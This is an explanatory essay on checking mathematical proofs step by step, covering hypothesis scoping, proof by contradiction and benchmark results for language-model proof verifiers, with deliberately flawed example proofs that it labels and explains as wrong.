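Take the problem "x is a positive number and x² = 3x. Find x." In this format, a solution could look like this:

| State | Change | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ANSWER = ?, x² = 3x, x > 0 | starting state, copied from the problem |
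| 1 | add x ≠ 0 | citation: a positive number is not zero |
| 2 | replace x² = 3x with x = 3 | computation: divide both sides by x |
| 3 | replace ANSWER = ? with ANSWER = 3 | computation: substitute the value of x |

The central rule is that the stated evidence must license every change. Write Sᵢ for the state after step i, and eᵢ for the evidence given for that step. The rule is:

changes from Sᵢ₋₁ to Sᵢ ⊆ changes that eᵢ licenses

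The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right, so any premise needed to apply the evidence must already be in the earlier state. If the solution skipped state 1, the division would break this rule, because x ≠ 0 would not yet be in the earlier state. Without the condition that x is positive, x ≠ 0 could not be justified, because x = 0 would also be a solution.

This is stricter than checking whether the new statement is true, because a step with a correct conclusion still fails if its evidence does not support the whole change.

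Different judges check different types of step. One redoes each computation, and another checks that each cited result exists and applies. A separate judge compares the starting state with the problem, because a convenient but unjustified assumption could otherwise enter there. If a judge rejects a step only because it relies on an unstated convention, the system can add the convention to the proof as an explicit assumption. The convention must have a published source, and people in the field must take it for granted. This is a sensible way to treat harmless hidden premises, but it can go wrong when usage varies, as it does among mathematicians over whether 0 is a natural number.

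### Not exposed, or exposed but overlooked

Saldivar and Slivinski distinguish two ways for an error to escape. The format may not expose it, in which case even a perfect judge would have nothing to reject. Or the format may expose it and the judge may overlook it. The chance of a miss is therefore:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(overlooked, given that it is exposed)

For example, if 5% of errors were not exposed and judges overlooked 10% of the rest, they would miss 14.5% of all errors. The format is meant to reduce the share of errors that are not exposed, but how many of the exposed errors are overlooked depends on the judge.

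Theoria also comes with a proof that hidden premises cannot go undetected. If a step needs an unstated claim, the claim either appears in the new state without a licence or is missing from it. In the first case, the judge can reject the unlicensed change. In the second, a correct judge should reject the state as incomplete. But noticing that a claim such as "x ≠ 0" is missing is the original difficulty, and the argument assumes a judge that always does so. The judges also have to find the differences between two states themselves, because Theoria has no program that lists them.

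An experiment can test this theory. If it is right, Theoria should have an advantage in catching hidden premises and invented citations, because its format makes these easier to see. It should have little or no advantage in catching arithmetic errors, which are just as visible in ordinary prose, or misapplied theorems, because the judge has to know the theorem's conditions in either format.

To test this, Saldivar and Slivinski used 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 fields, including algebra, physics, biology and economics. Each proof contained one planted error. They compared Theoria's judges with a single judge that assessed each proof as a whole. Both used GPT-5.5 with web search.

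| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by Theoria | Caught by judge of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

The results match the prediction. Theoria caught 12 errors that the holistic judge missed and missed one that the holistic judge caught, a net gain of 11, and hidden premises account for 9 of those 11. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (the paper's one-sided p-value is 0.0017, and the two-sided value is 0.0034). In an earlier test with 24 handmade errors, Theoria caught all of them, while the holistic judge missed two, both hidden premises.

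It is less clear that the format caused the improvement. Theoria also used specialised judges and examined one step at a time, and either could help a model find a missing premise. The equal scores on arithmetic are only weak evidence against these explanations. Closer attention to each step should help with arithmetic too, but both methods caught 19 of the 20 errors, which left almost no room for a difference.

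Theoria's judges see the problem and the full proof, and only their question is limited to a single step, so the experiment also doesn't test step-independent checking. Seeing the full proof probably matters for catching circular reasoning, where a proof relies on its own conclusion. Each step in a circular proof can follow from its premises, so a judge who saw only one step would have little chance of noticing the problem. The experiment therefore supports asking narrow questions about each change, but it gives no reason to hide the rest of the proof.

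The larger test also included 15 correct proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski do not report how many of them each method rejected. Their main evaluation, on 185 expert-level exam questions, suggests that the strict rules have a cost. Theoria declined to certify 80 answers, and the model that solved the problems had been right on 58 of those. (A judge of whole solutions was about as accurate on the answers it approved but made different mistakes, which is a reason to combine the two.)

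### What the format cannot expose

Theoria's judges cannot catch an error that causes no unlicensed change between states. Saldivar and Slivinski give the examples of misreading the problem and letting a term's meaning drift.

If the starting state has "at least" where the problem has "at most", the proof will answer a different question even if every later step is valid. This error is like the slip in line 1 of the theatre solution, but it comes before the first step. Theoria checks the starting state separately partly to catch such errors, but it can still miss a subtle misreading. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean have the same weakness, because a program can verify that a theorem follows but not that it is the theorem someone wanted.

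A strengthened premise is harder to catch when a term changes meaning partway through the proof. Suppose a proof begins by using "number" to mean a positive whole number, and correctly states that every number is at least 1. Much later it uses "number" for any whole number, including zero and negatives, and argues that x − y is a number, so x − y is at least 1. This strengthens the premise, as in the IMO solution, but even a verifier that compares the later use with the original statement will find that they match word for word.

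## Hypotheses that are assumed and never discharged

A proof can fail even if each line is correct under the assumption in force at that point. This happens when the writer assumes something, derives a result from it, and then presents the result as if it didn't depend on the assumption.

### A proof that works only for odd numbers

Suppose the problem is to prove that 8 divides n² − 1 for every integer n. The claim is false, since n = 2 gives 3. Here is a proof of it anyway:

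| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n is odd | supposition |
| 2 | n = 2k + 1 for some integer k | line 1, meaning of "odd" |
| 3 | n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) | line 2, algebra |
| 4 | k(k + 1) is even | one of any two consecutive integers is even |
| 5 | 8 divides n² − 1 | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 8 divides n² − 1 for every integer n | line 5, since n was arbitrary |

Lines 2 to 5 are fine. Squaring 2k + 1 and subtracting 1 leaves 4k² + 4k, which is 4k(k + 1). Since k(k + 1) is twice some integer, the whole expression is 8 times that integer. For example, n = 7 gives 48. If n is even, n² − 1 is odd, so the claim fails for every even number.

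At line 6, a step-independent verifier is given the premise "8 divides n² − 1" and the conclusion that this holds for every integer n. Neither mentions odd numbers. Going from an arbitrary n to every n is a standard move, and nothing in line 5 shows that n is restricted. If the verifier is also told to assume that the premises are correct, accepting the step is reasonable.

A capable model might still reject line 6 by trying n = 2, but that tests the claim instead of the step, and it works only if the claim is false and has a counterexample that is easy to find. Suppose the problem is instead to prove that n² + n is even for every integer n, which is true, and the proof deals only with odd n. It ends with "n² + n is even" and "n² + n is even for every integer n". A proof that also covers even n can end with the same two lines. A verifier that sees only those lines can't tell the two proofs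 apart, however good it is at mathematics, so it must either accept the incomplete proof or reject the complete one.

The missing information is in the surrounding text. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) makes this point about statements as simple as "a = b", which look underspecified in isolation but have a definite meaning in a proof. Here, line 5 means that 8 divides n² − 1 for the odd number n introduced in line 1.

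### The same proof with contexts

Writing the open hypotheses next to each line makes that meaning explicit:

| Line | Context Γ | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n is odd | n is odd | hypothesis |
| 2 | n is odd | n = 2k + 1 for some integer k | line 1 |
| 3 | n is odd | n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) | line 2 |
| 4 | none | k(k + 1) is even | true of every integer k |
| 5 | n is odd | 8 divides n² − 1 | lines 3 and 4 |
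| 6 | none | if n is odd, then 8 divides n² − 1 | lines 1 to 5; discharges line 1 |
| 7 | none | for every integer n, if n is odd, then 8 divides n² − 1 | line 6 |

The original line 6 can no longer come after line 5, because the rule for "every n" requires that n does not occur in any open hypothesis, and "n is odd" is still open. The writer has to discharge it first, which puts the restriction into the statement. Line 7 is a correct theorem, but it is not the one the writer was supposed to prove.

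With contexts, a verifier can find the mistake from one step and its premise, because the premise now reads "n is odd ⊢ 8 divides n² − 1". But if the problem is worded "Let n be an integer. Show that 8 divides n² − 1", the writer can stop at line 5 and never take the faulty step. Every step is then valid with its context, and the last statement matches the target word for word. The only sign of the error is that the last line's context is not empty.

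### Why valid steps with contexts are enough

We call a line Γ ⊢ A correct if A is true for all values of the variables that make every hypothesis in Γ true. If every step in a proof is valid with its context, every line is correct. We prove this by induction. For any line, we assume that all earlier lines are correct and choose values that make every hypothesis in Γ true.

- If the line introduces A as a hypothesis, then A is in Γ, so it is true.
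- If the line is an ordinary step, Γ contains the contexts of all its premises. The hypotheses behind each premise are therefore true, and so are the premises, because earlier lines are correct. A valid step from true premises gives a true conclusion.
- If the line discharges A to conclude "if A, then B", it relies on an earlier line Γ, A ⊢ B. If A is false, the conditional is true automatically. If A is true, everything in Γ, A is true, so B is true as well.
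- If the line concludes that A(n) holds for every n, it relies on an earlier line Γ ⊢ A(n) in which no hypothesis mentions n. Changing the value of n leaves Γ true, so A(n) is true for every value.

Proof by cases and proof by contradiction both assume hypotheses that must later be discharged. The last line of a proof holds under whatever hypotheses are still open, so the proof establishes its target only if no hypotheses remain open and the last line is the target. Logicians include the first condition in the definition of "theorem". In *Natural Deduction systems for some weak Subintuitionistic Logics* (2024), for example, a theorem is the conclusion of a derivation with no open hypotheses.

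*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) includes a similar induction for statements that relate two computer programs. Its system also allows a hypothesis to be discharged by proving it. If Γ, J ⊢ B and a separate proof establishes J with no hypotheses, then Γ ⊢ B. Mathematicians do this when they write "we assume Lemma 4 for now and prove it below". If they never prove Lemma 4, it remains an undischarged hypothesis.

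Without contexts, the induction would have to show that every line is true. It fails at line 1, because "n is odd" is not true of an arbitrary integer. If n is instead a particular odd number, say 7, lines 1 to 5 are all true, but the induction fails at line 6, because a fact about 7 doesn't extend to every integer. The false proof looks convincing because the reader takes n to be odd up to line 5 and arbitrary at line 6.

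The earlier argument for separate checks fails here too, but it works again if we write each line with its context and look for the first incorrect sequent instead of the first false statement. The original line 6 would be "n is odd ⊢ 8 divides m² − 1 for every integer m", where m stands for the general number. This sequent is incorrect because the left side is true when n is 3, but the right side is false. Line 5 is correct, so the step from line 5 to line 6 must be faulty.

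### Common forms of the error

A writer who says "without loss of generality" adds a hypothesis and claims that all other cases reduce to it. For example, to prove that a³ + b³ ≥ a²b + ab² for positive numbers a and b, a writer can suppose that a ≥ b. The left side minus the right side is (a − b)(a² − b²), and neither factor is negative. If b is larger, swapping the two letters leaves the inequality unchanged, so the same argument applies, which discharges the hypothesis that a ≥ b.

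Now consider the claim that a² ≥ ab for all positive a and b. If a ≥ b, multiplying both sides by a proves the claim. But swapping a and b turns the claim into b² ≥ ab, which is a different statement, so the case a < b does not reduce to the case a ≥ b, and the assumption a ≥ b remains undischarged. The claim is false when a = 1 and b = 2, because a² is 1 and ab is 2.

A simpler form is a forgotten case. The writer begins with "suppose first that n is odd", deals with odd n, and moves on without covering even n. This is easy to do when the first case takes three pages and the second was supposed to be trivial.

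A lemma proved under a condition can later be cited where that condition doesn't hold. Suppose a section opens with "throughout this section, p is a prime greater than 3" and proves a lemma stated only as "24 divides p² − 1". A later section might cite the lemma for every prime, although it fails for p = 3, where p² − 1 is 8. The prompt that Barkallah and colleagues give their verifier guards against this error by requiring it to list every hypothesis of each cited result and check that it holds. Under the same prompt, a proof is incorrect if repairing it would require adding an assumption or restricting the domain. The false proof above therefore fails, since it could be repaired by limiting n to odd numbers.

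A writer may also use a result outside its scope. Suppose a proof about remainders first considers even n and finds that 4 divides n². If the writer then uses "4 divides n²" in the case where n is odd, the cited line exists and was derived correctly, but it depends on the assumption that n is even, which no longer applies.

In the last form, the writer picks a number because it has some property. For example, a writer might argue that for every integer n there is a larger integer, so let m be one. Then m > n, and since n was arbitrary, m is greater than every integer. The mistake is that the choice of m depended on n. If the context records "m > n" as a hypothesis, then n occurs in a hypothesis, and the rule that would extend the conclusion to every n does not apply.

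Such a choice can also restrict the original variable. Suppose a proof reads, "Let n be a positive integer and let p be a prime factor of n. Then n ≥ p ≥ 2, so every positive integer is at least 2." The number 1 has no prime factors, so choosing p adds the unstated assumption that n > 1.

*LeanSide* (2026) provides one count of proofs that fail even though every step is correct. LeanSide is a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language, and experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. So about 30% of the flawed proofs had no wrong step. "Incomplete" also covers proofs that are missing something other than a discharge, so the share with an open hypothesis could be much lower.

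### ProofGrid's "assume" blocks

Most logic benchmarks can't measure this kind of error because their rules go from plain sentences to plain sentences and have no notion of scope. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) make this criticism of earlier benchmarks that use formulaic English in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They also note that one of these benchmarks, FLD, has a rule for picking a number with a given property but does not state the restrictions that make the rule safe.

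Their own benchmark, ProofGrid, asks language models to write and check proofs in a small language called NDL. The language covers "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", but not "for every n". A program evaluates each proof while keeping an assumption base, which is the set of statements in force at that point. There are three ways to build a proof:

- A rule application derives a new statement. Most rules require the statements they use to be in the assumption base.
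- A sequence runs several proofs in order and adds each result to the base for the next.
- An "assume" block adds a hypothesis p to the base and runs the proof inside its braces. If that proof ends with q, the result of the block is "if p, then q".

When the block closes, p and everything derived inside it leave the base. Discharge is therefore automatic, and the writer can't forget it.

In the odd-number proof, let O be "n is odd" and D be "8 divides n² − 1". A block that assumes O and derives D has the result "if O, then D". If the proof ends there and the target is D, the checker reports that the conclusion is wrong. If the writer uses D after the closing brace, the checker reports that D is not in the assumption base.

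Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models on 400 fairly easy problems that required proofs in this language. Their checker first repairs small slips, such as unbalanced brackets or "B and A" in place of "A and B". It then assigns the first remaining error in each failed proof to one of six classes.

| Error class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Syntax | the checker can't parse the proof |
| Not in the assumption base | a rule uses a statement that is not in force |
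| Malformed rule application | the statements have the wrong form for the rule |
| Malformed assumption | an "assume" block supposes something that is not a formula |
| Wrong conclusion | a step or the whole proof derives something other than the intended statement |
| Unbound identifier | the proof uses a name that it never defined |

One GPT-5 proof illustrates the second class. The model had to prove A and could use the fact that either C is false or A is true. If A is true, there is nothing left to prove. In the case where C is false, the model simply asserted A, which was the hypothesis of the other case. In a proof by Mistral's Magistral, the second case contains only the comment "We will break this down further in the proof". The proof never returns to that case, but this counts as a syntax error because NDL does not allow empty blocks.

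After repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the problems, o3 solved 80%, and GPT-4o solved 15%. For most models, fewer than half of the remaining first errors were syntax errors, and stronger models were more likely to fail for logical reasons. However, a model that solves 99% of the problems has only about four failures, which is too few to compare types of error. For weaker models, counting only the first error can miss a scope error that comes after a typing mistake.

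### Errors that models recognise in isolation

A harder set of 300 problems uses a version of NDL with a single rule, "from", which lets a model derive any statement that follows from up to five others. The table shows the results for nine leading models, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Most of the logical errors are steps that don't follow from the statements they cite.

| Model | Correct proofs | Proofs with a logical error (of 300) | Logical errors per 100 lines |
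|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 61 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 58 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 82 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 122 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 91 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 38% | 114 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 160 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 161 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 22% | 79 | 3.1 |

A low error count doesn't always mean better logic. The model o3 sometimes returned an empty proof, which counts as a syntax error. Most of Grok 4's first errors were also syntax errors.

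Some of the logical errors were very simple. GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and "if A4, then A10". For each proof with bad inferences, Arkoudas and Batzoglou picked one and asked the model that wrote the proof whether the conclusion followed. The nine models rejected all of these inferences and gave counterexamples. They also rated the difficulty from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard), and their average ratings were all below 2.

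This result strongly supports checking steps independently, since each model could have caught these mistakes by rereading its own steps separately. The test contained no valid steps, so it does not show how many of those the models would have rejected. It also has no bearing on undischarged hypotheses, because the sampled steps were wrong given the statements they cited and the errors were therefore visible in isolation, whereas the step in the odd-number proof looks reasonable on its own.

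Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn the inconsistency into a score. If x is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects, then:

stability = 1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

The score is not a probability, because it uses a logarithm to exaggerate small inconsistencies. They nevertheless read it as the probability that a random proof agrees with the model's separate judgements, so they take GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 to mean a nearly 40% chance of a conflict. GPT-5.2 contradicts itself on 58 of 300 proofs, or about 19%, which is still a lot but half the stated figure.

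### Whether one has to read the whole proof

Whether a hypothesis is ever discharged depends on the whole proof, so it can't be determined from a single step and its bare premises. This might suggest that only a whole-solution check can catch an undischarged hypothesis. A careful reader of the six-line proof would notice the word "odd" at the top and object at the end.

Reading the whole proof is much less reliable when scopes are nested. In one ProofGrid task, models check 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, each with about 215 "assume" blocks, typically nested about five levels deep. Arkoudas and Batzoglou inserted one error into each of nine proofs, so calling every proof correct would have scored 82%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 44%. On another set of 300 proofs, most with little or no nesting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored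 93%. Those proofs were mostly under 150 lines, so length may account for part of the difference.

A program can instead decide this by tracking contexts, as formal proof checkers do. It works out each line's context from the rules already given and rejects any step that breaks the condition on "every n". At the end, it checks that the context is empty and that the last statement is the target.

The program does not need to check whether n² − 1 equals 4k(k + 1). In the odd-number proof, it carries "n is odd" from line 1 to line 5 and rejects line 6. Whether a proof discharges all its hypotheses depends on the whole proof, but the program can compute this one line at a time.

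*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) describes an earlier version of ProofGrid that checks each "from" step in two stages. The checker first tests whether the cited statements are in force, and only then uses a logic solver to test whether the conclusion follows from them. A language model could do the second check, one step at a time, while a program does the first.

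For a proof in ordinary prose, a person or a model first has to identify the hypotheses and the lines each step relies on. If a model misses the link from line 5 to line 3 of the odd-number proof, line 5 gets an empty context and line 6 wrongly passes. An extra link usually does less damage, because it adds a hypothesis that may cause a false alarm but can't hide an open one. Tracking contexts also can't reveal a restriction that nobody wrote down, such as the one that comes with choosing a prime factor of n. If a proof uses "without loss of generality", the program can keep the hypothesis open until the writer supplies a reduction, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the reduction works.

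## Why proofs by contradiction are hard to check locally

In the odd-number proof, the writer lost track of a hypothesis that was true for half of all integers. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes something they expect is never true and tries to derive an impossible statement from it. This makes the lines hard to judge one at a time, and a mistake can produce the impossible statement the writer is trying to reach.

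### Lines that are false on purpose

An irrational number is one that does not equal any fraction of two integers. Here is the standard proof that √2 is irrational:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √2 = p/q, where p and q are positive integers with no common factor above 1 | supposition |
| 2 | p² = 2q² | line 1, squaring both sides |
| 3 | 2 divides p² | line 2 |
| 4 | 2 divides p | line 3, since 2 is prime |
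| 5 | p = 2r for some integer r | line 4 |
| 6 | q² = 2r² | lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | 2 divides q | line 6, as in lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | contradiction | lines 1, 4 and 7 |
| 9 | √2 is irrational | line 8; discharges line 1 |

The proof is correct, but no positive integers satisfy line 2. A verifier that checks whether each line is true should therefore reject line 2, which is a false alarm. If the system also marks every later line that depends on a rejected one, as PARC does, it will mark the conclusion too, even though √2 is irrational.

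Checking whether each line follows from its premises is better, but the verifier then needs the right premises. Suppose it checks line 8 and is given only that 2 divides p and 2 divides q. Those two facts don't contradict each other, since both hold for the fraction 2/4. The contradiction depends on the condition in line 1 that p and q have no common factor.

The verifier can't test line 6 by trying some numbers, as people often do with a doubtful step, because there are no values of p and q to try. It can only test the general rule behind a step, for example by checking "if 2 divides p², then 2 divides p" for ordinary values of p.

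### Anything follows from a contradiction

If a proof contains both A and "not A", any statement B follows. Since A holds, "A or B" holds, and since "not A" also holds, B must hold. By line 7 of the √2 proof, the writer has a contradiction and could validly add that 17 divides p, or that p is 5.

This makes "does it follow?" too lenient a test if the verifier applies it literally. Line 1 is never true, so every statement follows from any premise list that includes it, even "17 divides p". Shortening the list doesn't solve the problem, because line 2 is impossible too. The step "p² = 2q², so 17 divides p" is therefore valid, and a verifier could justify it by citing the irrationality of √2, which is the theorem the proof is meant to establish.

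A verifier therefore has to judge the reason the writer gives, such as "since 2 is prime", and not just whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Systems that hand steps to a solver have the same problem. If a model translates a step into a Lean theorem with contradictory hypotheses, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

### A contradiction caused by a slip

The same argument can be repeated with 4 in place of 2 under the root sign. Suppose √4 = p/q, where p and q have no common factor above 1. Then p² = 4q², so 4 divides p². The writer concludes that 4 divides p and writes p = 4r. Substituting gives 16r² = 4q², so q² = 4r², and by the same reasoning 4 divides q. This contradicts the assumption that p and q have no common factor, so √4 is irrational.

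√4 is 2, which is rational. The error is the step "4 divides p², so 4 divides p", which fails when p = 2, because 4 divides 4 but does not divide 2. The corresponding step for √2 works because 2 is prime. A good step-independent check catches this error, since the counterexample involves only the step's premise and conclusion.

If the verifier misses an error in a proof by contradiction, nothing later in the proof looks wrong. Someone who derives an absurd statement in a direct proof knows they have made a mistake and looks for it, but in a proof by contradiction the writer is trying to derive an absurd statement.

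In the blog post *Proofs By Contradiction And Other Dangers*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2011) discusses this danger in attempts to prove that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. He credits the point to the mathematician Henry Cohn. A typical attempt supposes that P = NP, derives a long series of lemmas and reaches a contradiction. If one of the lemmas is false, the contradiction may come from that lemma and not from the supposition. Lipton writes that neither he nor Cohn knows how to avoid this.

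A reader of the post objected that a false lemma can ruin any proof, so it is unclear why proofs by contradiction should be worse. I think the best answer is that a false lemma needs to accomplish something different in a proof by contradiction than in other proofs.

To complete a direct proof, a false step has to lead to the one statement the writer wants, but in a proof by contradiction it only has to contradict something, and false statements contradict many true ones.

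Proof by contradiction differs in the same way from its close relative, proof by contrapositive. Fleck explains in *Discrete Structures* that both start from the negation of the conclusion, but a proof by contrapositive has to end at the negation of the original hypothesis. The writer knows in advance where the proof must end, so a mistake is less likely to lead there. Fleck advises leaving proof by contradiction until late in a course, when students have a solid grasp of more basic methods.

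### Blaming the wrong hypothesis

A proof can also reach a genuine contradiction without any slip and then reject the wrong hypothesis:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n is even | supposition |
| 2 | n² is odd | supposition |
| 3 | n = 2k for some integer k | line 1 |
| 4 | n² = 2(2k²) | line 3 |
| 5 | n² is even | line 4 |
| 6 | contradiction | lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | n² is not odd | line 6, rejecting line 2 |
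| 8 | no integer has an odd square | line 7, since n was arbitrary |

The square of 3 is 9, so line 8 is false. Yet each inference looks sound by itself. Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other. Rejecting a supposition after reaching a contradiction is a standard rule, and so is generalizing from an arbitrary n to every n.

The contradiction shows only that the two hypotheses can't both be true. Rejecting line 2 leaves the hypothesis in line 1 undischarged, so the full form of line 7 is "n is even ⊢ n² is not odd", which is correct. Line 8 then treats n as arbitrary, although it is still assumed to be even. The proof rejects "n² is odd", but for an odd number such as 3, the contradiction comes entirely from "n is even". Readers can easily miss the error because they expect a contradiction to finish the argument, but this proof discharges only one of its two hypotheses.

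The √4 argument fits this pattern too. Let L be the false rule that 4 divides p whenever it divides p². The argument correctly establishes:

L, √4 is rational ⊢ ⊥

The writer blamed the rationality of √4, when the false statement was L.

Even the correct √2 proof involves such a choice. Line 1 supposes both that √2 is a fraction and that the fraction is in lowest terms. The writer can reject the first part only because every fraction can be put in lowest terms. Suppose a writer instead began with "√4 = p/q, where p and q are odd". Then p² = 4q², so p² is even, but p² must be odd because p is odd. Every step is valid, but the contradiction shows only that 2 is not a quotient of two odd numbers. A writer who concludes that √4 is irrational has rejected the wrong part of the supposition.

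An automatic checker can make this mistake systematically. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model solve logic puzzles one claim at a time, such as "Alice's pet is the cat". A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities and rejects any claim that contradicts those it has already accepted. On 14 puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 12 with this program. It solved all 14 when the program also showed which unfilled entry had the fewest options left.

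Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program tests whether a claim is consistent with earlier claims, not whether it follows from the clues. This design is reasonable for puzzles that a model can solve by direct deduction. But if the model entered a guess to see where it led, the program would record the guess as a fact and reject any later correct claim that contradicted it.

### Results that leak out

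Lines derived from a false supposition can also cause trouble if the writer uses them elsewhere after the contradiction. A familiar proof that there are infinitely many primes starts by supposing that p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are all the primes. Let N be their product plus 1. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime divides N except possibly N itself. N is therefore prime, but it is larger than every prime on the list, which is a contradiction.

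This proof is correct, and it contains the line "N is prime". Someone might later cite that line as a general fact that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 gives a prime. The first five cases give 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime, but the sixth gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

Some lines in the proof are safe to reuse. For example, "Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1" is true of any list of primes, complete or not. But a verifier can't identify which lines depend on the supposition from their wording alone. The simplest safe policy is to ban the reuse of every line outside the proof, as Jaśkowski's boxes and ProofGrid's "assume" blocks do. The reasoning program in *Generative Logic* (2025) does the same, and also deletes any subproof whose assumption turns out to be false.

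### Theorems about nothing

The theorem "if n is odd and 4 divides n², then n is prime" is true because no integer meets both conditions. A proof could derive a contradiction from them, conclude that n is prime, and discharge both hypotheses properly. Every step would be valid and the final context would be empty, so both a step check and a structural check should pass it.

The problem is obvious in this example, but a theorem can have six technical conditions that no object satisfies together without anyone noticing. The proof may never mention a contradiction, because the writer doesn't know there is one. The theorem is still vacuously true, so a verifier that accepts it has not made a logical error.

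*Generative Logic* counts a conjecture as proved only if the proof uses all its premises. This rule excludes superfluous conditions, but it wouldn't exclude the theorem above, because the contradiction follows only from both conditions together. A more direct test is to look for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

### Evidence on language models

Early tests of logical reasoning made little use of suppositions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated questions, needs only one rule, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". In 2023 its successor, PrOntoQA-OOD, extended this to six rules, which *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) lists. Two of them, proof by cases and proof by contradiction, require subproofs with their own hypotheses.

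A newer test suggests that arguments by contradiction are still harder for models than most other kinds. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a model a paragraph of premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Their program builds each question from seven forms of argument. Among questions that needed the same number of arguments, accuracy averaged over models was 10.4 percentage points lower if one of the arguments was by contradiction, and 5.7 points higher if the question used the simple "if A, then B" rule.

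GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 89%, but Chen and colleagues found that a rule that exploits the wording of the questions, without any reasoning, scores about 80%. The test also measures only whether models reach the right answer, and there is little direct evidence on whether they can find a fault in a finished proof by contradiction.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often models make suppositions in their own work. It draws on 1,260 solutions from five models, covering competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. Language models divided the solutions into about 248,000 steps and labelled each step's role and the links between steps. An "assumption" is a premise that the solution marks as not necessarily true, and it sets a scope for the steps that depend on it.

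Assumptions made up 2.8% of the steps. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction, in which a later step refutes an assumption, and 2,514 patterns of case search, in which the model tries one assumption after another. Together these covered 42% of the assumptions. The counts are approximate because the best model's links had an F1 score of 0.65 against human labels (F1 combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect). The "refutes" label also covers ordinary corrections, so some of the 161 may not be proofs by contradiction.

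When a model searches through several mutually exclusive cases, at most one can be right, so most of the work also happens under false hypotheses. This is apparently common even when the task is only to find a number or choose an answer.

Lee and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat deliberate falsehoods differently from ordinary errors. They suggest judging whether an assumption is plausible, or whether a search covers all the options, but they don't develop a test for either. Their judge uses PARC's three labels, which include no separate label for a correct deduction from a false assumption.

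The judge's input also contains only the question and earlier steps at most two links away. For line 4 of the √2 proof, that would include the impossible equation in line 2 but not the supposition that explains it. The researchers reviewed 153 steps that the judge had marked as errors and found that 30 were not errors. They do not report how many of those 30 came after an assumption.

This may affect one of Lee and colleagues' main findings, that 80% of erroneous steps have no connection to the final answer. They attribute this particularly to approaches a model tried and abandoned. But some of the steps counted as erroneous could be correct deductions from an assumption the model was right to drop.

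### Rewriting the proof directly

Many proofs by contradiction don't need the false supposition. Scientific American's *In Praise of Proofs by Contradiction that Aren't* uses the infinitude of primes as an example. Take any finite list of primes, without supposing it is complete, and let N be their product plus 1. N has a prime factor, but no prime on the list divides N, so that factor is missing from the list.

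Every line is now true, and a verifier can test it on specific numbers. Multiplying the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and adding 1 gives 30,031, which is divisible by 59, a prime not on the list. The line "N is prime" is gone, so nobody can misuse it later.

The same approach works for arguments that no largest or all-powerful object exists, because such an object would have to surpass itself. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this the "no self-defeating object" argument. MacIver (2018), in *Self-defeating objects and diagonal arguments*, gives the largest number as an example. The direct version is that for every number n, n + 1 is larger.

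A direct proof that √2 is irrational counts factors of 2. Squaring a number doubles how many times 2 divides it, so for any positive integers p and q, p² contains an even number of 2s and 2q² contains an odd number, which means they can't be equal. For example, if p = 7 and q = 5, then p² = 49 contains no 2s and 2q² = 50 contains one. The same argument for √4 compares p² with 4q². Both contain an even number of 2s, so the argument stops before reaching the false conclusion that √4 is irrational.

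Rewriting doesn't always remove the contradiction entirely. The page *proof by contradiction* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, explains that proving "not A" means deriving a contradiction from A, and the claim that √2 is not a fraction has this form. The direct proof still relies on supposing that p² and 2q² are equal, in which case they would have the same number of factors of 2. But that supposition lasts for one line instead of eight, so there are far fewer steps where an error could go unnoticed.

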